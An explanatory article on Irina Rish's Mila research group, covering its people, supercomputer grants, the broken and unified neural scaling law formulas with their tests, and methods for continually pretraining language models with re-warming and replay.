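# Irina Rish's students and collaborators at Mila and their work on scaling

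## Rish's lab, its researchers and their interest in scaling

Irina Rish is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. She and a changing group of students and collaborators study scaling, or how a neural network's performance changes as its size, data and computing power increase.

Their best-known work on scaling has two parts. In 2022, Ethan Caballero, Kshitij Gupta, Rish and David Krueger published the broken neural scaling law (BNSL), a formula for predicting performance when the usual trend bends. Starting in 2023, Gupta, Adam Ibrahim, Benjamin Thérien, Rish and others studied how to update a language model with new data without retraining it from scratch. Several of these people had a second supervisor or a main post elsewhere, and some had started on their subjects before working with Rish.

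### Scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its parameters are the numbers inside it, often billions of them, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. Developers track progress through validation loss, the average prediction error on text held out from training, so a lower loss is better.

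Validation loss usually measures upstream performance, which is performance on the kind of data used in pretraining. Downstream performance is performance on other tasks that people care about, such as answering exam questions. In a 2022 interview, The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, Caballero said that upstream performance was just the first thing people knew how to predict, and that nobody cares about it that much.

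A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates performance to compute, data, parameters or some other quantity that a developer increases. The simplest kind is a power law, y = b·x^(-c), where y is, for example, the loss, x is the compute, and b and c are fitted constants. If a hypothetical model has a loss of 4.00 at its starting budget and c = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), about 0.89, reducing it to 3.57. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 3.18 and then 2.83. Halving the original loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

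Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log b − c·log x, a straight line with slope −c. A researcher can therefore train a few small models, fit a line to their results and extrapolate to a larger model that nobody has trained yet. This has an obvious appeal for a university group because small models cost less to train, though Caballero warned in the interview that people had mostly shown extrapolation to work upstream.

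Scaling laws also help developers decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. As Caballero remembered the result, a billion times more compute called for a model a million times larger and a dataset a thousand times larger. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow at the same rate, so the same increase in compute would make each roughly 32,000 times larger. Under the newer rule, developers run short of text much sooner. Caballero had asked Kaplan how much text the most capable organisation could gather, and the estimates ranged from 500 billion to 10 trillion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion.

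### The chair, the course and the supercomputers

Rish came to Montréal in 2019 after two decades at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, where, according to the CERC in Autonomous AI Lab, she worked at the intersection of neuroscience and AI. The lab is named after her Canada Excellence Research Chair (CERC), which the Canadian government funds. CERC-AAI Lab's *Canada Excellence Research Chair in Autonomous AI* lists the grant as ten million dollars over 2020 to 2027. The programme's stated goal is to make AI more flexible, robust and broad, partly by borrowing from biology, neuroscience and psychology. Its listed research topics include scaling laws and continual learning (methods by which a network learns from new data without losing what it learned from the old).

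Rish was teaching scaling by the winter of 2022. Her Université de Montréal course, *Neural Scaling Laws and Foundation Models* (2022), had early lectures on GPT-3 and on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay arguing that general methods that use more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Foundation models are large pretrained networks that others adapt to many tasks. Students presented papers and did projects. At least one project, J. C. Layoun and Alexis Roger's work on aligning a model that handles both images and text, became a paper with Rish the same year, as CERC-AAI Lab's *Projects* shows. (Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend.) Rish's 2025 course, *Continual Learning, Scaling & Foundation Models*, combined the group's two subjects.

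The workshop series on neural scaling laws began in October 2021, slightly before the course, with Caballero among the organisers and speakers of the first. *The 4th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) was held in New Orleans with the subtitle "Towards Maximally Beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The theme a year later was scaling, alignment and open-source AI. The lab organised *The 8th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2025), held over two evenings in San Diego, with the chip company Cerebras and the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI. By then the programme had moved towards the cost and speed of running trained models. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and MIT have spoken in the series, so Montréal students could present new results to people who train the largest models, as Caballero did with BNSL.

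Computing power was harder to get. In the 2022 interview Caballero said he was trying to get a student researcher job somewhere so that he would have "access to the big compute" during his PhD. That November Rish's collaboration won an award from INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme that gives researchers time on government supercomputers. It received 5.9 million GPU-hours on Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, according to INCITE Project's *Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI*. That is equivalent to running about 680 of Summit's V100 chips nonstop for a year. Rish was the only one of that round's 56 winners based in Canada, according to India Education Diary's *Université de Montréal’s Professor bags a big U.S. prize honour*.

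Rish led the project as principal investigator and bid jointly with partners that included EleutherAI and LAION, two non-profit groups that build open models and datasets, along with the Jülich Supercomputing Center in Germany, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and IBM Research. According to an abstract for a May 2023 talk at the Flatiron Institute (2023), they joined forces because universities and non-profits had historically lacked access to industry-scale computing.

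In April and May 2023 a team from the company Together, Stanford, ETH Zurich, Ontocord, EleutherAI and Mila used Summit to train the first models, RedPajama-INCITE-3B and 7B. These are open language models with about three and seven billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. That August and September Gupta, Thérien, Ibrahim and five colleagues trained three models of 9 billion parameters for their research on updating models. Two were trained on different datasets of 300 billion tokens and the third on a mix of both. Few university groups could have run that experiment on their own machines. The lab also thanks Oak Ridge for time on Frontier, Summit's successor, and Rish has since won several awards under ALCC, another Department of Energy computing programme.

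### Who worked with whom

Caballero was a master's student at Mila at the time of the interview. In an online discussion of BNSL, Rish described herself as his primary supervisor since 2020, and Krueger wrote that he was co-supervising Caballero's PhD. Caballero's first papers with each of them were about a different problem, how to keep a model working on data unlike its training data. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two of these for 2021, one with Krueger as lead author and one whose authors include Rish and Yoshua Bengio. In 2026 Caballero posted *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, an extension of BNSL, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

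Gupta is the only junior researcher who co-wrote both BNSL and the first papers on updating models. In January 2024, he finished a master's thesis at the Université de Montréal on making deep learning more efficient to run and train. Chandar Lab's *Theses* lists Rish and Sarath Chandar, another Montréal professor, as joint supervisors. He then joined OpenAI's technical staff, according to Chandar Lab's *People*.

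Rish and Eugene Belilovsky jointly advise Thérien, a PhD student. In *About Me*, Thérien describes a first degree at Concordia University in Montréal and a master's at Waterloo on recognising objects in laser-scanner data. Thérien's connection to Belilovsky predates the one to Rish. Belilovsky's *Group* page lists Thérien as an undergraduate researcher in 2021. Thérien's recent papers are mostly about training one model across many machines that communicate little, and about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training.

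Ibrahim's place in the lab is less clear. Mila's *Adam Ibrahim* profile lists him as a Université de Montréal alumnus. He co-led the main 2024 paper on updating models with Thérien and Gupta. ML Anthology's *Ibrahim, Adam* also lists a 2023 paper on defending networks against deliberately misleading inputs, which he co-wrote with Rish, Krueger, Ioannis Mitliagkas and others. He is therefore at least a regular collaborator of Rish's.

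The other collaborators are colleagues more than students. Krueger, who works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, was at Cambridge for part of this period and is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and Mila, according to MATS's *David Krueger*. Belilovsky, whose affiliation in the papers is Concordia, runs a research group on efficient training and names Rish among its frequent collaborators. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) lists Montréal affiliations for Timothée Lesort, Quentin Anthony and Mats Richter. It also lists EleutherAI for Anthony, who had worked on the RedPajama-INCITE models the year before. Lesort specialized in continual learning and had published on it with Rish in 2021.

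### Where the interest in scaling came from

In the interview, Caballero traced his interest in scaling to a 2017 Baidu paper, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, rather than to Rish's supervision. He heard about the paper that year at a talk where the researcher Ian Goodfellow was enthusiastic about it, then mostly forgot about it. In 2019 the machine-learning researcher Aran Komatsuzaki told him that scaling was going to take over everything, and by his account he stopped being neutral around the middle of that year. He was already paying attention to scaling when OpenAI's papers made it popular in 2020.

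This is one person's memory, from a conversation full of jokes and gossip, and the published transcript includes a correction to one of his stories. But the dates make sense. He had settled on scaling before Rish became his supervisor and two years before the first workshop.

The lab's interest in scaling probably came partly from its students. The lab's *News* page lists ten papers from March to June 2021, and judging by their titles, they are about continual learning, causal inference, reinforcement learning and models that must cope with unfamiliar data, not scaling. The first scaling workshop followed in October. Caballero also says that he got Jordi Armengol-Estapé, an intern at Mila, into scaling, and that Armengol-Estapé made a shirt with the slogan "scale is all you need", which Rish turned into merchandise to raise money for computing. But Rish could easily have become interested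 in scaling without Caballero, since GPT-3 had come out in 2020 and much of the field was looking at the same scaling curves.

Caballero got supervision, co-authors and an audience from Montréal. Rish and Gupta are both on the BNSL paper, and Caballero lectured on it in Rish's course *Towards AGI* and at her workshop. Rish's publication list also includes an earlier paper on scaling laws for image classifiers, with Caballero as an author. BNSL appeared in October 2022, and the lab's announcement, in *News* (2022), dates the INCITE award of supercomputer time to 14 November. Summit therefore played no part in the first version of the group's best-known formula.

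The case that the lab mattered is much stronger for the work on updating language models. The lab already studied continual learning, and the eight people on the 2024 paper are the same eight it lists as the team for the 9-billion-parameter models. The lab calls Summit essential to testing the methods at that size. As a grant holder, it has reason to say so, but it is hard to see where else the group would have found the machines.

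Even here, Rish seems to have contributed more by bringing people together than by supplying ideas. Lesort had published a paper on continual learning in 2019, Thérien already knew Belilovsky, and Anthony brought experience from EleutherAI. In its announcement, *INCITE 2023 Award*, EleutherAI describes the winning bid as joint work with Mila and LAION and thanks people at half a dozen organisations. The collaboration continued after Gupta left. Two of Belilovsky's PhD students, Singh and Janson, led a follow-up paper, *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025), with Ibrahim, Thérien and Rish among their co-authors.

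## Predicting performance when scaling trends bend

A power law has one slope on logarithmic axes, so it describes a network that improves at a steady rate. Many measured curves are less regular. In double descent, a network's test error falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again. On some arithmetic tasks, a network learns almost nothing until its training set reaches a certain size, and then improves quickly. BNSL covers these cases and ordinary power laws with a single formula.

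### Why one power law is not enough

The function y = a + b·x^(-c) is a power law plus a constant a for the error that no amount of scaling removes. Its first derivative, −bc·x^(-c-1), is negative for every x, so the curve never rises and cannot show double descent. Its second derivative, bc(c+1)·x^(-c-2), is always positive, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. An error rate that stays flat, drops suddenly and levels off again has an inflection point, where the curve switches from bending downwards to bending upwards, which this function cannot have.

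Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, checked four earlier formulas, M1 to M4, in this way. M1 is the plain power law, M2 adds the constant, and M3 adds a shift that lets the curve start flat. None of these three can turn upwards or have an inflection point on linear axes. M4, which Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed in 2022, includes the error of random guessing and can have an inflection point. But M4 gives exactly one size for each error, so it can't fit a double-descent curve, which reaches the same error at several sizes.

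### The BNSL formula

BNSL joins several power laws end to end:

y = a + b·x^(-c0) · ∏(1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(-c_i·f_i)

As before, y measures performance and x is the quantity that a developer increases. The product runs over the breaks, from i = 1 to n. The constants work as follows:

- n is the number of breaks, so the curve has n + 1 roughly straight segments on logarithmic axes.
- a is the limit beyond which y cannot improve, however large x becomes.
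- b sets the height of the curve.
- c0 is the steepness of the first segment.
- c_i is the change in steepness at break i. A negative value makes the curve shallower or turns it upwards.
- d_i is the value of x at which break i happens.
- f_i is the width of break i. A small value makes it sharp.

Far below a break, x/d_i is tiny and the factor in brackets is almost 1, so the break has almost no effect. Far above it, the 1 hardly matters and the factor becomes (x/d_i)^(-c_i), so the steepness is c0 + c_i.

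Suppose a = 0, b = 1 and c0 = 0.1, with a single break at d1 = 10^6 where c1 = 0.4. The curve's steepness increases from 0.1 to 0.5 at the break. At x = 10^8 the error is about 0.025, while extending the first segment gives 0.158, more than six times as much. Someone who had trained only small models would badly underestimate the large one's performance. If c1 were −0.2 instead, the error would start rising after the break, and a second break could bring it down again, producing double descent.

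Astronomers already used curves of this kind. Hernandez and colleagues wrote down something close to the one-break version for neural networks in 2021, but only in passing, and they did not fit it to any data.

### How well it extrapolates

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that BNSL can fit almost any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. They therefore fitted each formula to results at smaller scales and scored its predictions for larger ones. Their main test was reasonably fair because it used a benchmark that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released with M4, a competing formula.

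The vision part covers three families of image network, pretrained on varying amounts of data and then tested on recognising birds, objects and so on from 5, 10 or 25 examples of each category. The language part combines error rates on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, with the upstream loss of language and translation models. The latest version of the paper gives these shares of tasks on which each formula extrapolated best:

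| Formula | Vision (72 tasks) | Language (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2.8% | 10% |
| M2 | 4.2% | 5% |
| M3 | 9.7% | 10% |
| M4 | 13.9% | 0% |
| BNSL | 69.4% | 75% |

The margins vary a lot. For one large network on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, BNSL's predictions were off by about 0.7%, M4's by 3% and M1's by 13%. For another network on a smaller image set, BNSL was off by roughly 20%, while M1, M2 and M3 were off by only 8%.

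The paper also fits dozens of curves from other people's publications, including double descent in translation models and game-playing agents. One prediction extends to scales over 100,000 times larger than those in the fitted data. Others use results from seven sizes of GPT-3 to predict the eighth. This worked for some tasks, but Caballero and colleagues warn that on many others the results vary too much between runs and seven points are too few. A curve with one break has six constants, only one fewer than the number of points. They also note that organisations with more compute can collect more points, and so may be able to predict performance at larger scales than universities can.

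Unless the paper states otherwise, each of its plots covers the region around one break, with the held-out points further along the curve. A win in the table mostly means that BNSL followed a bend that had already begun, which is much easier than predicting one that had not.

### Whether it can predict the next break

Caballero and colleagues studied this with four-digit addition. They trained a tiny transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on sets of 144 to 1,008 sums. The main plot averages more than 1,000 runs at each size. The error started to fall much faster at about 415 sums. To predict the rest of the curve, they needed results from training sets of at least 720 sums, well past that point.

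Noise was part of the problem, so they repeated the exercise with noiseless data simulated from the fitted curve, but they still needed points up to 415. They concluded that if a sharp enough break lies far enough beyond the data, no current method can predict what comes after it.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that BNSL works within a known set of regimes but cannot predict when the next break will come. Caballero replied that it can if the break is wide enough, though this requires a very large number of training runs. He agreed that it cannot predict when a sharp break will come.

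The table in the worked example shows how much the break at 10^6 lowers the curve before that point, compared with the first segment alone.

| x | Wide break (f1 = 1) | Sharp break (f1 = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.4% | undetectable |
| 10^5 | 3.7% | undetectable |
| 5×10^5 | 15% | 0.004% |
| 10^6 | 24% | 2.7% |

The curve shows no usable sign of the sharp break until x is most of the way to it, and extra runs at smaller scales would not help predict it.

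The wide break already causes a drop of 0.4% at a hundredth of the distance. If individual runs differ by about 2%, averaging 100 of them reduces the noise to 0.2%, which makes the drop just visible. A researcher would need that precision at several scales, because the slope of the first segment also has to be estimated from the data.

Even then, a coming break is easier to detect than to locate. When f1 = 1 and x is small, the drop is approximately c1·x/d1, so early data can be used to estimate the ratio of c1 to d1 but not either value with much precision. Doubling both, to c1 = 0.8 and d1 = 2×10^6, again gives a drop of 0.4% at x = 10^4, and at 10^5 the drop is 3.8% instead of 3.7%. The two curves are almost impossible to tell apart over this range, but at 10^8 the value is 0.007 instead of 0.025, a difference of nearly a factor of four.

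So Caballero's reply is correct in principle, but for expensive models the objection mostly stands. The post's author thought that, as of November 2022, the method was purely theoretical for large language models because it needed so many runs.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) encountered the same limit with a different approach in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They trained a network on artificial scaling curves with random breaks so that it would output a range of likely continuations instead of a single curve. They criticize BNSL for giving no measure of uncertainty, and for extending a rise forever if the last observed segment is rising, although such curves usually come down again.

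Their system learns to predict that downturn. But they left out the case where a falling curve has an unseen break ahead, because with so little information "almost anything could happen". A flat stretch is also ambiguous, since the network may have reached its limit or may be about to improve.

### Several inputs at once

BNSL describes scaling in one quantity at a time, but a developer has to choose model size, amount of data, training time and learning rate together. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (UNSL, 2026), Caballero, Priyank Jaini of Google DeepMind, Krueger and Rish extended the formula to cover several inputs. The full UNSL equation is long but has only a few kinds of parts.

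The main part is BNSL with x replaced by a product of powers of the inputs. A break happens wherever that product reaches a certain value, so on a chart of two inputs it is a line instead of a point. For example, if a break comes when parameters times tokens equals 10^18, a network with 10^8 parameters reaches it at 10^10 tokens, and one with 10^9 parameters reaches it at 10^9 tokens.

Each bottleneck term depends on a single input. A small network or a small dataset sets a minimum error, however large the other is. Near the best achievable performance, the equation reduces to y = a + b1·x1^(-c1) + b2·x2^(-c2), the form of the Chinchilla law.

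Other terms make performance worse as x increases. In the simplest case the curve is y = b·x^(-c) + g·x^h, where the first term falls with x and the second rises, giving a U shape. This shape suits the learning rate, which slows training if it is too small and disrupts it if it is too large. A similar term models overfitting, which happens when a network trains on the same data repeatedly and begins to memorise it. That term is close to zero when the network passes over the data only once.

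Finally, UNSL limits how bad the predicted performance can get by adding reciprocals. The expression (A^(-1) + L^(-1))^(-1) is close to A when A is much smaller than L, and close to L when A is much larger. L can be the error of random guessing, for example.

Caballero and colleagues compared UNSL with three simplified versions of it (A1, A2 and A3), the Chinchilla form, and a 2023 formula by Muennighoff and colleagues for language models trained on repeated data. UNSL extrapolated best on 14 of 23 vision tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, and the simplified versions did best on the rest.

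Neither of the two published formulas performed best in any comparison, but they were weak baselines for vision. The Muennighoff formula, designed for the loss of language models, was wrong by a factor of nearly three on one car-recognition task.

The cut-down versions are a better test. With unlimited breaks, all three and UNSL can approximate any positive, continuous surface, so UNSL's wins must come from its restrictions, not from an ability to take more shapes. In the U-shaped curve above, the two slopes determine how sharply the curve turns, while the general formula leaves this free. If real networks follow this restriction, imposing it rules out many wrong extrapolations.

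One experiment supports this quite directly. Caballero and colleagues varied the learning rate, the spread of the initial weights and the number of training steps, and gave UNSL and a less restricted formula the same number of constants. The two formulas fitted the training points almost equally well, with typical errors of 3.5% for UNSL and 3.8% for the other. On the held-out points, the errors were 5.1% for UNSL and 8.1% for the other formula.

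The score of 8 out of 9 on language tasks is weaker evidence for UNSL than it appears. In eight of the nine tasks, the models saw their data only once, which makes UNSL identical to A3. Only the ninth task tests the overfitting term, and there UNSL's error was about half of A3's.

UNSL still needs data close to a break. The authors tested this with a puzzle in which a network sees 40 bits and has to learn whether four particular bits contain an odd number of 1s. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. UNSL predicted the later improvement, but a noise-free simulation showed that the region covered by the fitted points had to come close to every break.

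Having several inputs may still reduce the compute this takes. Since a break is now a line, a group could perhaps find part of it by training small networks for a long time, then work out where larger networks will reach it.

### Outside tests and rival formulas

Other researchers have found BNSL useful for describing curves they already have. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the one-break version to measure when a language model's loss starts to fall more slowly during training. To get stable fits, it sets the parameter *a* to zero, works in logarithms and replaces the original search for starting values with estimates.

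*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) reports that a one-break curve best described the effect of more data, while an ordinary power law with a floor was enough to describe the effect of more parameters.

Prediction has gone less well. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models that predict how a scene will change when a robot moves. They fitted four formulas to models of 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then predicted the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. Zholus belongs to Chandar's lab at Mila but did the work at Meta, and none of the BNSL or UNSL authors took part. The average misses, in thousandths, were:

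| Formula | Real robot scenes | Simulated kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second-order power law | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| BNSL, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| UNSL, one break | 1.4 | 5.7 |

In the second-order power law, L = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C), the slope changes steadily with compute C instead of at particular breaks. It has four constants, two fewer than BNSL. BNSL still clearly beat the ordinary power law, and all the prediction errors were small compared with an error floor of roughly 0.2. UNSL came last on the simulated kitchens, but Zholus and colleagues fitted all four formulas to compute alone, so UNSL had no second input and its extra terms were probably a handicap.

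In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict language models' scores on 66 downstream tasks. They gave one-break BNSL each model's true future loss, so it only had to predict the corresponding accuracy. In the ten main results they list, it did better than a simple S-shaped curve on four and worse on six. Both had about four times as much error on model families that differed from those used for fitting.

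Hu and colleagues argue that no simple formula can fit every task, since some scores rise with scale, some stall and some get worse. They instead use a small neural network that takes the loss on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores as input, and it beat BNSL on nine of the ten. The comparison is a little unfair to BNSL, because the network was given the first fifth of each new model's scores, while BNSL applied a curve fitted to other models. The result is still a reason not to assume that a curve fitted to one family will carry over to another.

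The Skaling law, from Meta, is a much simpler rival to UNSL for language-model pretraining. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, start from the fact that Chinchilla adds one term for parameters N to another for data D. This implies that the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Their measurements contradict that, so they added a single exponent k:

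L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is Chinchilla. Any other value makes the effect of data depend on model size. In most of their tests, the change cut the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The gain was largest where model size and data were badly out of balance. On the largest runs of one dataset, the error fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%.

Skaling also needs less data. Videau and colleagues trained small models on many amounts of text and models of many sizes on a little text, but skipped training large models on a lot of text. This took about a tenth of the compute of the full set of runs on one dataset and about a fifth on their own dataset. Skaling kept most of its accuracy, while Chinchilla's error on the largest runs rose to between 10% and 15%.

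Skaling always predicts that more parameters or more data will help, so unlike UNSL, it cannot represent double descent or overfitting. Videau and colleagues compared Skaling with Chinchilla and Farseer, another recent formula, but not with BNSL or UNSL. Nobody has yet shown whether UNSL's extra terms improve predictions enough to justify the added complexity in ordinary language-model pretraining.

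## Updating a language model without retraining it from scratch

When a large new dataset becomes available, developers usually mix it with the old data and train a new model from random weights. This works well, but they have to process the old data again every time. Suppose four datasets of 100 billion tokens each arrive one after another. Retraining on everything after each arrival means processing 100, 200, 300 and then 400 billion tokens, or 1,000 billion in total. Continual pretraining, in which developers train the existing model further on each new dataset, requires processing 400 billion. For n datasets of equal size, full retraining requires processing (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens, so the saving grows with each update.

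### Why a finished model is hard to update

The learning rate is the size of the step by which training changes a model's weights. Developers usually raise it to a peak within the first 1% of training, then lower it gradually to about a tenth of the peak. If training continues at that low rate, the model learns new data slowly. Raising the rate again ("re-warming") speeds up learning, but the larger steps also overwrite some of what the model learned before, which is known as forgetting.

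Gupta, Thérien and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023). They used Pythia 410M, an open model with 410 million parameters that had already been trained on the Pile, a mostly English dataset from 2020. They continued training it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer dataset from similar sources, without reusing any of the old data.

They first tried raising the learning rate over 0%, 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the new data. After 50 billion tokens, the choice made almost no difference. Jumping straight to the peak rate caused a brief spike in the loss but no lasting harm.

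The height of the peak learning rate mattered more. A higher peak gave a lower final loss on SlimPajama but a higher one on the Pile. At all three peaks tested, the updated model did better on SlimPajama than a model trained on SlimPajama alone. A model updated with a low, constant learning rate did best for the first 100 billion tokens but later fell behind. A developer with a fairly small new dataset may therefore do better without re-warming.

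Gupta and colleagues also re-warmed the model while continuing to train it on the Pile. The loss still rose, so a change of data could not be the only cause. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated this test in 2024 with their own 405-million-parameter model. At the original peak learning rate, the loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 when they stayed with the Pile and by 0.35 when they switched to SlimPajama. At double that rate, the figures were 0.2 and 0.45. The switch seems to have added about 0.25 in both cases, and re-warming caused the rest.

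### The 2024 recipe

Ibrahim and colleagues combined re-warming with two other steps, re-decaying and replay. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Load the finished model and reset the optimiser, which normally keeps running averages from earlier training. Developers who release a model rarely publish these, and keeping them made no real difference in a test.
2. Re-warm by raising the learning rate steadily to its original peak over the first 1% of the new run.
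3. Re-decay by lowering the rate along a cosine curve, so that it reaches a tenth of the peak when the new data runs out.
4. Throughout the run, replay old data by using it to fill a fixed share of every batch.

The cosine curve in the third step is η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πs), where η is the learning rate and s goes from 0 to 1 over the decay. In these experiments the rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003, so it was 0.000165 halfway through the decay.

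Replay was "compute-equivalent", meaning that each old token replaced a new one. With a new dataset of 100 billion tokens and 5% replay, the model would train on 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones, using the same compute as training on 100 billion new ones. This makes it possible to tell whether replay is worth using when compute is fixed.

The harder test was a change of language. Ibrahim and colleagues took the 405-million-parameter model, which had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, and gave it 200 billion tokens from a German web crawl. The final losses were:

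| Training | Pile | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| 10% replay | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Full retraining on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Before the model was trained on German data, its loss on the Pile was 2.17. Training without replay raised that loss by 1.39, and 1% replay prevented about half of the increase. With 25% replay, the average loss on the two datasets matched that of full retraining, while the update processed 200 billion tokens instead of 500 billion. The updated model was slightly worse than the retrained one on the Pile and better on German.

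The saving depends on already having the first model. A developer without it would process 500 billion tokens either way, and might as well mix the datasets from the beginning. The average gives the two datasets equal weight, but someone who cared mainly about English would want more replay, and someone who cared mainly about German could use very little.

For the larger test, Ibrahim and colleagues used models of 9.6 billion parameters, which they round to 10 billion, and the INCITE allocation on Summit. Each run took 276 of the machine's nodes, or 1,656 GPUs. They moved from the Pile to SlimPajama with 5% replay, which halved the cost compared with retraining on both:

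| Training at 10 billion parameters | Pile | SlimPajama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Full retraining on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

The updated model again did slightly worse than the fully retrained model on the old data and slightly better on the new. It averaged 47.7 across 13 benchmark scores, compared with 48.0 for the retrained model.

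One large gap doesn't show in that average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the retrained model scored 37.8% and the updated one 28.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their limited training data caused the gap. This explanation isn't very satisfying, because both models had trained on about 600 billion tokens from the same two datasets. The team trained each model only once, so chance may have played a part.

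There is also less evidence for the cases where developers would most like to save money. The 10-billion-parameter test covered only the mild shift between two English datasets, and the German test used only the small model. Nearly all the experiments involved a single update. Replay requires the old data, which the developers of many open-weight models don't release. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the model could generate substitute text, but leave this for later work.

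In one experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues trained on SlimPajama's seven sources one at a time, from the largest to the smallest, instead of mixing them. They used replay and re-warmed the learning rate for each source, but the model had trouble adapting to each new one, and the final results were poor. They blame the repeated re-warmings and shifts in data, and recommend mixing sources whenever possible.

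### Infinite learning rate schedules

Re-warming causes some forgetting by itself, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to avoid re-warming. They took the idea of an infinite schedule from earlier work on image models. This schedule raises the learning rate once, lowers it to a moderate level and holds it there as long as new data keeps arriving. When the developer wants a finished model, a short final phase brings the rate down quickly.

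The developer saves a copy of the model just before this final phase. Users get the finished version, while training on the next dataset resumes from the saved copy, at a learning rate that is still fairly high. With this schedule, the developer also doesn't have to decide in advance how long training will last, as they would with a cosine curve.

In the 2024 tests, infinite schedules performed about as well as cosine schedules, both on one dataset and on three successive pieces of SlimPajama. But the three pieces were random samples of the same data, so the model had little to forget.

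In 2025, Singh and colleagues tested real shifts in training data by training models of 570 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, then 100 billion of computer code and finally 100 billion of German. Without replay, the infinite schedule caused less forgetting than repeated cosine schedules. With the setting that preserved the most English, the model learned code slightly less well, but a higher constant learning rate almost closed that gap.

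The benefit was small compared with that of replay. After the code stage, average scores on seven English benchmarks were:

| Schedule | No replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cosine | 38.58 | 46.37 |
| Infinite, lower constant rate | 40.09 | 46.39 |
| Infinite, higher constant rate | 39.31 | 46.81 |

Replay added six to eight points, and the better infinite schedule added 1.5 points without replay and 0.4 with it. Replay also helped more than the schedule in a similar experiment on images. After the model was trained on two further datasets, its accuracy on the first was about three points higher with the infinite schedule and about 21 points higher with 5% replay.

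Singh and colleagues recommend the infinite schedule as the standard choice for continual pretraining, which seems a bit strong for language models. Their cosine schedule returned to a peak learning rate of 0.0003, while the infinite ones stayed at 0.0001 or 0.0002. Gupta and colleagues had already found that a lower peak reduces forgetting, so some of the benefit may come from taking smaller steps at the start of each dataset. A cosine schedule with a lower peak would have been a useful comparison. Either way, the infinite schedule has the practical advantage that a developer can stop or resume training at any time.

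### Getting more out of replay

Rish and Chandar also worked with Abbes, Subbaraj and others on *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). The team trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. They also trained one model, with about a billion parameters, on Arabic and Japanese.

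They combined replay with gradient alignment. A gradient is the direction in which a batch of text would push the model's weights. Learning from a French batch also helps the model's English if the gradients from the French and English batches point in similar directions, but damages it if they point in opposite directions. Gradient alignment favours weights for which the directions agree.

To encourage this with almost no extra computation, Abbes and colleagues used a method called Reptile. Every 500 batches, it keeps only part of the change in the weights over those batches. In the simplified form they give, a weight that had moved from 1.00 to 1.50 would go back to 1.05. Earlier theoretical work had shown that repeating this step approximately rewards gradients that agree.

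Combining Reptile with 50% replay gave the least forgetting at every model size. In the five-language test, the model's average loss on earlier languages improved slightly. The effect on benchmarks was less consistent. For models with 560 million parameters, 25% replay gave an average of 66.4 on three benchmarks, and adding Reptile raised it to 67.5. The combination brought no substantial average gain for the billion-parameter models. At 6 billion parameters, a model trained with the combination scored 76.8, well above the 72.6 of a model trained on all three languages at once, a result Abbes and colleagues call unexpected. The three benchmarks are in English, so they mostly measure how well the models kept their first language.

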